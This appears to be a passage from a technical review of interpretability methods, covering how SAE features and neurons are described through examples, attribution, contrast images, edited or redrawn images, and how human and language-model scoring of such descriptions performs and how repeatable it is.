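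Shortening a text can move the remaining words towards the beginning, where models often behave differently. For instance, Delisle and Tan found SAE features in Llama models that are active almost only on the marker that begins a text. A program that shortens examples should keep this marker but ignore activations on it.

### Later versions

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied an improved version of Neuron to Graph to SAE features. The method starts from a random sample of up to 16 activations rather than the strongest ones. It finds the shortest ending of each text that keeps at least half the activation, then tests which positions can be wildcards. It also adds a padding token at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on a word's position.

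The paper's aim was to catch descriptions that are too broad, using little compute. Its example is a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" can score well because it covers every real activation, even though it also predicts many false ones. The paper acknowledges that the method captures only very simple patterns and its 64-token passages may be too short to show the most interesting behaviour.

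Neuron to Graph is still in use. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses it to find word patterns for features that represent whole steps of reasoning. Language models can now run more flexible tests than word substitution. In *SAGE* (2025), a model proposes several explanations of a feature and tests them by running new text through the network. At least one hypothesis must be a negative control, which predicts that certain text will not activate the feature.

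*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe a feature from its pattern in the SAE's dictionary, without any examples. With the same amount of training data for each layer, 49% of the 27-billion-parameter model's descriptions for layer 16 agreed with existing example-based ones, but only 20% did for layer 53. The models learned from example-based descriptions, so they may have picked up some of the mistakes in them.

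### Attributing an activation to earlier words

Attribution can estimate all the words' contributions together, whereas masking needs a separate run for each word. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses integrated gradients to show which words in a sentence activated an SAE-type feature. Hong and colleagues' method splits the numbers at each position into one part per input token and carries the parts forward through the layers, so that a feature's activation is a sum of contributions from the tokens.

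Hong and colleagues also tested whether the source of a signal matters more than the place where it appears. They gave language models questions along with false information, and used a classifier to detect signs of untruthfulness in the models' activations. An existing method masked the tokens where those signs appeared. Their method masked the same number of tokens, but chose the ones that contributed most to the signs. On one benchmark, Llama 2 7B's accuracy with the false information was 10%. Masking the tokens where the signs appeared raised it to 26%, and masking the sources raised it to 43%. Masking the sources worked better for all six models on that benchmark and for four of the six on another.

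This is good evidence for the method, although the signal came from a classifier rather than an SAE. For SAE features, the only evidence given is a few example passages. The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. If "waiter" affected the feature only by directing attention to "forgot", the method would give it no credit.

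### Showing the causes to the describing model

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether this kind of information improves descriptions. One of their features was active on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the" in passages about anatomy, so highlighting those words gave the describing model little useful information.

Their system, CircuitLens, estimates how much each earlier token $s$ contributed to a feature's activation at token $t$ through each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

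$$c_s = A_{ts}\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r}_s)$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is how strongly the head attends from $t$ to $s$, $\mathbf{r}_s$ is the information at $s$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the pattern in that information that the head would turn into input for the feature. The system keeps the active token and the tokens with unusually large contributions, and hides the rest. For one feature whose activations alone had shown no clear pattern, this method revealed that the active words referred to things already mentioned, or followed words such as "the", "this" and "former".

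They compared the resulting descriptions with those from a method that highlights the active tokens in full passages. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature, responsiveness whether the feature is more active on natural text that fits, and purity whether its strong activations are mostly on such text. The averages over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Shown to the describing model | Text searched for examples | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
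|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages, active tokens highlighted | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Attributed tokens only | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Attributed tokens only | 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

CircuitLens had higher clarity in all ten layers when it used the same source text, while purity hardly changed. It did worse on all three measures when it used the smaller source, which it also sampled differently, so attribution did not make up for having less text.

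Attribution may not explain the whole improvement, because CircuitLens also groups the examples by what caused the activation, describes each group and merges the descriptions. It also prompts the describing model to look for repeated words and punctuation before meaning, which could improve clarity by itself. A fairer test would change only which tokens the system marks, with the same passages and prompt. The result also comes from transcoders, and the method would need a different form of attribution to work with SAEs.

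The extra work is practical for selected features. Analysing the inputs for 1,000 features took about 8 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features would take roughly 130 hours per layer.

A display for human readers can keep the other words visible. In the restaurant example, it could shade the full stop and underline "waiter" and "forgot".

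## Separating properties that appear in the same place

Underlining "waiter" shows which word a feature depends on, but not whether its meaning, its spelling or its grammatical role matters. Crops and masks have the same limit. If every crop for the red-spot channel shows a patch that is red, round and shiny, any of the three properties could explain the activation.

Separating them takes inputs that have some of the properties without the others:

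| Input | Red | Round | Shiny | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Red felt button | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| Blue glass marble | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Red satin ribbon | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Grass | No | No | No | 0 |

The felt button shows that shininess isn't necessary to activate the channel. The marble shows that redness matters, and the ribbon shows that roundness does. Grass has the lowest activation but is the least informative, because it lacks all three properties, and any of them could account for the difference.

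The marble and the ribbon are good contrast examples, which are inputs that produce little or no activation, shown beside inputs that produce strong activation. Researchers can look for contrast examples in a dataset or make them by editing other inputs.

### Finding matched images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, use contrast examples to remove misleading words from automatic descriptions. Their method, FALCON, takes the images that strongly activate a unit and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP then picks the five captions that best match each crop from a very large collection. FALCON scores each word $w$ in those captions by

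$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{q \in T} \max_p\, C^{w}_{q,p}$$

where $T$ is the set of crops and $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is how well caption $p$ matches crop $q$ if the caption contains $w$, and zero otherwise.

For one unit, the top words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A komondor is a sheepdog whose white coat hangs in cords. The label "white dog" is too broad for this unit, even though it matches the top two words, because many white dogs hardly activate it.

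To find images like those, FALCON uses the rest of the layer. The layer represents each image as a list of activations, one per unit, scaled so that the list has length 1. FALCON averages the lists for the strongly activating images and selects image $j$ as a contrast example for unit $i$ if

$$h_{j,i} < \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{h}_{j,-i} \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-i} \ge 0.7$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the unit's activation on the image, and $\epsilon$ is its average activation over the dataset. $\mathbf{h}_{j,-i}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-i}$ are the image's list and the average list without unit $i$. Their product is large when the other units respond to the image much as they do to the strong examples.

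Suppose a layer has only four units, for dogs, whiteness, books and shagginess, and the researcher is studying the last one:

| Photograph | Dog | White | Books | Shaggy | Match without "shaggy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strong example | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Smooth white dog | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Bookcase | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both photographs activate the shagginess unit weakly, but only the smooth white dog passes the threshold of 0.7.

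For the real komondor unit, the captions of the contrast examples included "dog" and "white", so FALCON discarded those words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For another unit, the contrast examples were mostly vans and similar vehicles, and the words it kept included "ambulance" and "side", which suggests the side view of an emergency vehicle.

White dogs that don't activate the unit show that whiteness isn't sufficient, but it may still be necessary, so they don't justify discarding "white". If the unit responds only to coats that are both white and shaggy, smooth white dogs would lead FALCON to discard "white", and shaggy black dogs could lead it to discard "shaggy". Showing a reader the contrast examples would be safer than using them only to delete words.

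Kalibhat and colleagues asked people which words fitted the strong crops but not the contrast examples. The participants accepted 84% of FALCON's words. In a second study, covering 115 units, participants preferred FALCON's words to those of two earlier methods 86% of the time. But they were looking for words that fit only one group, and of the methods compared, only FALCON tries to select such words. The studies show that the words describe how the two groups of images differ, but not that they predict the unit's activation on new images.

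FALCON also needs more than ten strongly activating images per unit, and only about 20% of the units in the layers that Kalibhat and colleagues studied had that many. *CoSy* (2024), which compares methods of describing neurons, could apply FALCON to only three layers of a ResNet-18.

Combining units sometimes helped when a single unit's top images showed unrelated things. One unit's top images included rockets and morel mushrooms, and another's included fly agaric mushrooms and coral. The images that strongly activated both units showed only morels.

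### When a low activation is informative

An image chosen only for its low activation may have nothing in common with the strong examples. An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, so thousands of images tie for the lowest activation. A program that takes the first few of these might return unrelated images, such as a bus, a bowl of soup and a wedding.

The lowest-ranked images are more useful if the unit's output can fall below its usual level. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular orientation. Only 11% of inputs give a positive value, and a ReLU sets the rest to zero. Before the ReLU, the average value is about −200, and the ranking below zero is meaningful. Images near zero mostly show straight lines or no curves. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred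 orientation.

Curves with the right shape but the wrong orientation are excellent contrast examples. After the ReLU, they have the same activation as a picture with no curve, so the researcher couldn't use the activation to pick them out.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used both ends of the ranking to describe nerve cells in V1 and V4, two areas of the monkey visual cortex. Many of these cells are active even without a preferred stimulus, so an image can suppress them as well as excite them. The researchers ranked 1.2 million photographs using "digital twins", networks trained on recordings to predict each cell's response. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs for each cell, then used the captions to describe what excites the cell and what suppresses it.

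The researchers used the least activating photographs only for the 166 of 205 V4 cells and 343 of 438 V1 cells that had enough baseline activity to suppress. A cell that is nearly inactive for most images is like the SAE feature, and its lowest-ranked photographs provide little information about it.

Another model generated new images from the descriptions to test them. A program adjusted each image's position, size and angle to suit the cell, and the digital twin predicted the cell's response. The table shows how many cells had at least one image whose predicted response fell in the top or bottom 5% of the cell's responses to natural images. The last column gives the results for random photographs with the same adjustments.

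| Area and description | Target | From description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites the cell | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, what suppresses it | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, what excites the cell | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, what suppresses it | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression is harder to describe in V1 because an image can fail to match a cell's preferences in many ways, and one description may not cover them all. V1 cells also respond to precise angles and spacings, which are hard to put into words. The digital twins predicted all these results, and the researchers have not yet shown the generated images to monkeys.

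Finding what suppresses a cell also doesn't show which property of the strong examples matters. If eyes excite a cell and stripes suppress it, we still don't know whether the cell responds to an eye's roundness or its gloss. A matte ball would be a better test than more stripes because it is round but not glossy.

### Changing one property at a time

Even a large dataset may not contain the right contrast example, such as a matte ladybird. A researcher can make one by changing a single property of an input, then measure how much the activation changes. She should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the colour of the leaf under the ladybird, to check whether the unit reacts to any edit.

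Many of the photographs that most strongly activate the curve neuron show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues tested this by drawing simple curves and varying their orientation and curvature. Although the drawings contained no clocks, the best ones produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

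The neuron might still have been responding to any shape with an edge at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. The corners activated the neuron when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner was closest to that curve. The researchers then rounded the corners in steps, and the highest activation rose with every step. So the neuron responds partly to edges and partly to roundness.

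These experiments also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Comparing averages over several versions of each edit is therefore safer than relying on a single edit.

Drawings can also mislead if the researcher chooses the wrong kind. A unit in the next layer responded to drawings of upward-facing curves and of curves at two other angles. Photographs suggested a simpler explanation, that the unit detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

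Most concepts are harder to draw than curves. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that edits photographs instead. A language model, GPT-4V, plans experiments on a unit and writes short programs to run them. It often begins with the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, then generates new images or uses an editing model to change existing ones. For example, it can compare a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse.

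One experiment shows that this can separate properties that usually occur together. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background, and tested it on pictures with the pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 units in the final layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier using only those 22 units was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier. Using a standard statistical method to choose 22 units gave 75.7% with the same biased data and 86.5% with balanced data.

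This test is more convincing than asking people whether MAIA's descriptions sound right, because units that relied on the background would have lowered the accuracy. But it covers only one classifier, with an artificially strong link between breed and background.

The results also depend on whether the editing model makes the requested edit. If the agent tries to remove a bow tie but it stays in the picture and the activation stays high, the agent may conclude that bow ties don't matter. The editing model was less reliable at removing things than at replacing them, so the researchers instructed MAIA to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. The agent can also favour its first guess. To limit this, it can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

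MAIA's descriptions were less accurate when it had only real photographs or only generated images than when it had both, probably because it can get ideas from photographs and then test them by editing images.

Newer agents use much the same tools. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA but uses newer language models and gives them more freedom in how they write and display experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA-style agent labels visual concepts, including SAE features. It is instructed to run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

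Text is easier to edit, since replacing "forgot" with "remembered" leaves the rest of the restaurant sentence unchanged. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses a looser comparison, between two contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each SAE feature's activation over each story and takes the difference, which should be close to zero for features of the subject but not for features of the contrasting attributes. This is a quick way to find candidate features, but the stories differ in many words, so a single-word edit is a better test of what a feature responds to.

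### Changing the feature and redrawing the image

Editing an image requires someone to guess which property to change. *From Activation to Intervention* introduces RecSAEI, a method that avoids this guess by changing an SAE feature's activation inside a vision transformer instead. It then uses a decoder network to turn the patch activations back into a picture, which shows what has changed.

If $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the list of activations at patch $p$, the edited list is

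$$\mathbf{h}'_p = \mathbf{h}_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, \mathbf{w}_k$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is feature $k$'s activation at the patch, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the feature's pattern in the SAE's dictionary, and $\gamma$ is a multiplier that the researcher chooses. Suppose the activation is 3. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts three copies of the pattern, which removes the feature. Setting it to 2 adds three copies, which doubles it, and setting it to 1 changes nothing.

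The formula keeps the original activations and adds only the change from the edit. Changing the activation and rebuilding the whole patch from the SAE's dictionary would be simpler, but the SAE's approximation errors would then show up in the picture along with the edit.

RecSAEI edits only the most active patches, which it selects using the 80% rule described earlier for masks. The edited patches pass through the network's last layer, and the decoder generates an image from the result.

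The images that most activated one bird feature showed pale tail feathers, while images with low activation did not. But the feature could also have represented something else, such as the tail's pose, how prominent it was, or whether the bird was flying. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail in the redrawn picture became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents white tail feathers.

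### Testing the redrawn images

The researchers tested whether such pictures help with the two-image test described earlier, in which GPT-5.6-Terra judges which of two new photographs activates a feature more. They used two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four datasets: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of network and dataset, they randomly chose 1,000 eligible features. To be eligible, a feature had to have five suitable pairs of photographs and be neither too common nor mostly active on backgrounds.

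The two photographs in a pair had to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs. Otherwise, a judge could often answer correctly by noticing that one photograph showed the right kind of bird. One photograph had to rank above the 85th percentile for the feature's activation, and the other's activation had to be less than 15% as high.

The table shows how often GPT-5.6-Terra was right, in per cent, with different evidence.

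| Dataset and network | Text description | Top images | Top and redrawn images | Top and low-activation images | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
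| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

The low-activation images helped much more than the redrawn ones. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy by about 4 to 7 points on birds and cars, but only by about 2 points on ImageNet. The gain may be smaller on ImageNet because a low-activation image there could show almost anything, while one from a bird dataset still shows a bird and so matches the top images in many ways.

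Adding the redrawn images to the other two kinds raised accuracy in seven of the eight rows, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since each accuracy figure has a sampling error of at least 0.6 points.

For DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding the redrawn images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the judge otherwise had only the top images, and by 0.7 points when it also had low-activation images. The researchers point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the right photograph easier to identify. This could explain why the redrawn images didn't help, but not why they lowered accuracy. A possible reason for the drop is that DINOv3's SAE was less accurate on ImageNet, with a squared error of 115 compared with 62 to 75 on the other datasets. Changing a poorly learned feature may produce a misleading picture.

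The judge was also more accurate when it saw the images than when it saw a summary of them. In a smaller test on 200 NABirds features, adding redrawn images to the top- and low-activation images raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. When GPT-5.6-Terra first turned the same evidence into a one-sentence description, accuracy stayed at about 67% with or without the redrawn images. Two common measures of description quality, CLIP similarity and overlap with the active region, also hardly changed as the evidence improved. A short label can therefore omit a distinction that is visible in the examples, and standard scores may not detect the omission.

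The judge was also more accurate when a coloured overlay showed the strength of each patch's activation than when a contour only outlined the active patches. With top images alone, it was right 70.6% of the time with the overlay and 67.0% with the contour. With redrawn images added, the figures were 72.1% and 70.5%. An overlay shows which patches matter most within a large active area, but it also tints the image, so it belongs beside the original, as in this experiment.

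The evidence for overlays is fairly weak, because this comparison also used only 200 features. In the other test on 200 features from the same network and dataset, the judge scored 63.4% with the top images. The gap between the two tests is larger than the gap between overlays and contours.

### The feature or the decoder

A redrawn image depends on the decoder as well as the feature. The decoder has learned what pictures usually look like, so it may add details that tend to accompany a property. If birds with white tails usually have pale wings, changing the tail feature might lighten both.

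The researchers checked the redrawn images by running them through the network again and measuring the feature. If they had increased the feature, its activation should be higher than in an image redrawn without the edit. For features of individual patches, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. It moved consistently as they changed the multiplier in steps for 63.1% of the combinations of feature and image they tested.

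In more than a third of cases, the picture did not show the change the researchers had made, at least as measured by the network. The SAE or the decoder could be at fault, and it's impossible to tell which from the picture alone. A clear visual change is therefore not enough to name a feature.

But not everything in the redrawn images can come from the decoder. GPT-5.6-Terra used them to make predictions about ordinary photographs that the decoder hadn't altered, and its accuracy usually improved. Details that came only from the decoder would have been unlikely to help. The redrawn images seem to contain real information about many features, but they are unreliable for any particular one.

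The method was more reliable for features of DINOv3's class token, which summarises the whole image. The decoder can't draw this token, so the researchers edit the patches that influence it. They score each patch feature $k$ by

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\, (\mathbf{g}_p \cdot \mathbf{w}_k) \right|$$

where $\mathbf{g}_p$ shows how small changes at patch $p$ would affect the class-token feature. A patch feature scores highly if it is active in the image and the class-token feature is sensitive to it. RecSAEI combines the patterns of the highest-scoring features and moves the patches in that direction. On NABirds, the class-token feature then changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. For one such feature, a bird's neck gradually turned from brown to grey with black spots.

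A simpler approach is to move the patches directly along $\mathbf{g}_p$. At one strength, this raised the class-token features by an average of 342.5 inside the network. But after the decoder drew the images and the network processed them again, the features were 18.5 lower than before the edit. With the same size of edit, RecSAEI raised them by 99.8 inside the network and 33.9 after the images were processed again. A large effect inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee that the image shows the feature.

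It makes sense to run each redrawn image through the network again, discard those that fail the check, and treat the rest as suggestions to test on real photographs. For the tail feature, a researcher could avoid relying on the decoder by whitening the tail in a photograph of a perched bird and darkening it in a photograph of a flying one. If the activation rises for the perched bird and falls for the flying one, colour is a better explanation than flight.

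## Do the examples let a reader predict the unit?

A reader can find a set of examples convincing and still misunderstand the unit. A researcher can check the reader's understanding by asking them to predict the unit's response to new inputs. The simplest version is the two-image test from RecSAEI's benchmark, in which the reader says which of two new inputs activates the unit more.

The result depends heavily on the pairs. Suppose one reader saw full photographs for the red-spot channel and concluded "woodpecker", while another saw crops and concluded "red spot":

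| New pair | Reader who thinks "woodpecker" | Reader who thinks "red spot" |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker with a red crest, or a sofa | Right | Right |
| Woodpecker with no red on it, or a red button | Wrong | Right |
| Red button, or a red wall | Has to guess | Right |

With only pairs like the first, the crops would seem to add nothing. RecSAEI's benchmark avoids this by pairing similar photographs.

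A reader may also do better than chance without seeing any examples, for instance by guessing busy photographs if these usually activate units more than plain ones do. A control group that sees no examples shows how much of the accuracy comes from such guesses. Small improvements take many answers to detect. At around 70% accuracy, each set of examples needs about 1,900 independent answers before a difference of 3 percentage points is twice its standard error.

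In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) found that real images were better explanations than synthesised ones. This supports using reference samples, at least over the synthesis methods of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) studied a different task, in which people predict the effect of covering part of an image. A reader who thinks the unit responds to woodpeckers could choose well between whole photographs but wouldn't know whether covering the bird's head matters more than covering its wing. This task is therefore a natural test of crops and masks.

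### Newer synthesised images

Synthesised images have since become more realistic. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that starts from real reference images and adjusts a random image until its activations are distributed like theirs. For each channel, the program sorts the activations in the synthesised image's map from lowest to highest. It does the same for each reference image, averages the sorted lists, and compares values of the same rank:

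$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(x_{(r)} - \bar{y}_{(r)}\right)^2$$

Here $x_{(r)}$ is the $r$th smallest of the $n$ activations in the synthesised image's map, and $\bar{y}_{(r)}$ is the average of the $r$th smallest activations in the reference images' maps. If the synthesised map contains 5, 0, 1 and 2, and the averaged reference list is 0, 1, 3 and 7, the program pushes the 5 towards 7 and the 2 towards 3, regardless of where these values occur in the image.

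The choice of reference samples therefore affects the synthesised image too. For a unit inside the network, the program cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by the unit's average activation, and keeps the top 50, with at most one per photograph. If those 50 leave out one of the unit's concepts, the synthesised image probably will too.

When VITAL synthesised images for whole classes in a ResNet-50, CLIP recognised the intended class in 67% of them, compared with 30% for the best earlier method tested and 69% for real photographs. Heavier corruption of the reference images lowered CLIP's figure to 47%. The ResNet-50 still classified more than 99% of the synthesised images correctly, so its accuracy barely reflected how much harder they had become for CLIP to recognise.

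The results for units inside the network are less clear. Across 90 neurons, VITAL's images activated the neuron about as strongly as its top 50 photographs did, with an AUC of 0.56, while two older methods scored 0.31 and 0.26. But people in the user studies had little confidence in their interpretations of these images. High activations and recognition by CLIP also don't show that a reader could predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph.

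### Judging whether a model relied on a border

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people judge what a model uses. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers on photographs. For one, they added a thick black border only to photographs from 30 classes, so the border helped predict the class. For the other, they added it to every photograph, so it carried no information about the class.

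Participants saw explanations for bordered photographs and said whether the border had affected the prediction. The researchers determined the correct answers by cropping out the border, which lowered the class score by an average of 31% in the first classifier and 0.3% in the second.

The study had 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each person judged 14 explanations, seven from each classifier. One group saw CRP heatmaps with reference samples chosen by relevance. The other four groups saw a single heatmap per photograph, made with LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP (which scores regions by covering many combinations of them) or Grad-CAM (which enlarges a weighted sum of a layer's activation maps).

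| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

In the CRP group, 89.1% of answers were correct when the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% when it had not. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants in every group were better at noticing the border's influence than at ruling it out. This may be partly because LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps sometimes highlighted the border even for the classifier that did not use it.

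Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated CRP lowest for clarity, perhaps because there was more to take in, and the most confident group did little better than chance. Asking people whether they find examples clear is therefore a weak substitute for asking them to predict something.

The study shows that the CRP display helped as a whole, but not which parts of it helped. For each of the four most relevant channels, participants saw a heatmap, a masked copy of the photograph, a row of masked reference samples and a suggested label. The labels came from MILAN, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. The LRP group saw only one heatmap. The 24-point gap between the two groups could come from choosing examples by relevance, from cropping or masking them, from separating the heatmaps by channel, or from the labels, since a label that mentioned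 a frame or an edge might have been enough on its own.

No group in the original study saw examples chosen by activation, and none saw the same examples uncropped. A follow-up could independently vary whether examples are ranked by activation or relevance, whether photographs are cropped, and whether heatmaps are shown. With 25 people in each of the eight groups, it would need 200 people. If scores varied as much as in the original study, comparing the 100 people who saw one ranking with the 100 who saw the other could detect a difference of about 5 points. All groups would need to see the same labels, or no labels.

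Participants also knew about the border in advance, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results. Checking for a known problem is easier than noticing an unexpected one, such as the watermark on the photograph of a safe.

### Language models as readers

Testing people on thousands of units would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually have one language model describe the examples and another make predictions from the description. Four scores are common, including the detection and fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues used:

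| Score | Task for the scoring model | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature will activate | Correlation between predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the feature | AUC for active and inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the right ones | AUC for correct and incorrect markings |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage fits the description | Average precision |

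A simulation score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Predictions that are all double the true activations still score 1, because the score is a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale.

To calculate average precision, a program ranks the passages from highest to lowest activation. At each passage that fits the description, it calculates the share of passages so far that fit, then averages these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four passages fit, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, and the score is about 0.92. A low score means the feature also activates strongly on passages the description doesn't cover.

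All four scores test a description rather than the examples. A short description can leave out what the examples show, as in RecSAEI's benchmark, so two sets of examples could get the same score even if one is much more useful to a person looking at them directly.

### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben and colleagues examined whether a feature gets a similar score when the procedure changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with Gemini Flash as the scoring model. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

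$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from one run to another. A value near 1 means that each feature's score stays about the same across runs, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. Estimates from a sample can fall slightly below 0.

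The researchers compared five random draws of examples and two models that wrote the descriptions (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini). They also compared each description with three paraphrases. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
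| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores had no reliability across draws. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed, but they averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where 0.5 is chance. The features barely differed in their fuzzing scores, so there was little difference to measure reliably.

Differences in score between draws may not show how much the choice of reference samples matters, because a draw seems to change more than the samples. Each draw takes ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest, and the describing model writes a new description from them. For one Pythia feature, all five descriptions were about algebraic equations and nearly identical, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Differences between the descriptions can't plausibly explain this range, and van der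 Ben and colleagues attribute it to the passages used for scoring. The paraphrase test supports their explanation, because simulation was highly reliable when the scoring passages were fixed.

The average scores suggest another problem:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
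| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

If each feature's passages were chosen independently, the average simulation score over 239 Pythia features should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, because chance differences between features would mostly cancel out. It varied by more than 0.6, and the same draws scored high or low for both language models. Something common to all the features in a draw must have affected the scores. It may have been a random seed that set the order of the scoring passages, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

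That would make only part of the instability specific to this experiment. A shift that affects every feature equally leaves their ranking unchanged, but the rankings changed too. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the best ten in another no more than expected by chance.

The simulation task may have added noise. The paper describes the task as predicting an activation for every token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If the experiments used that prompt, each correlation came from far fewer predictions.

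Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with that of changing the type of SAE. The random draw accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores. (The main text gives 59% for simulation on Pythia, while the appendix gives 50%.) The type of SAE accounted for 3% or less, except for detection on Apertus, where the appendix gives 15%. In every case, the text collection, draw, describing model and wording together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE.

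This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of SAEs across papers that used different procedures. The problem is slightly less serious than it sounds, because the result compares the sum of four sources of variance with a single source. For detection on Apertus, the type of SAE mattered more than the describing model or the wording, and almost as much as the draw.

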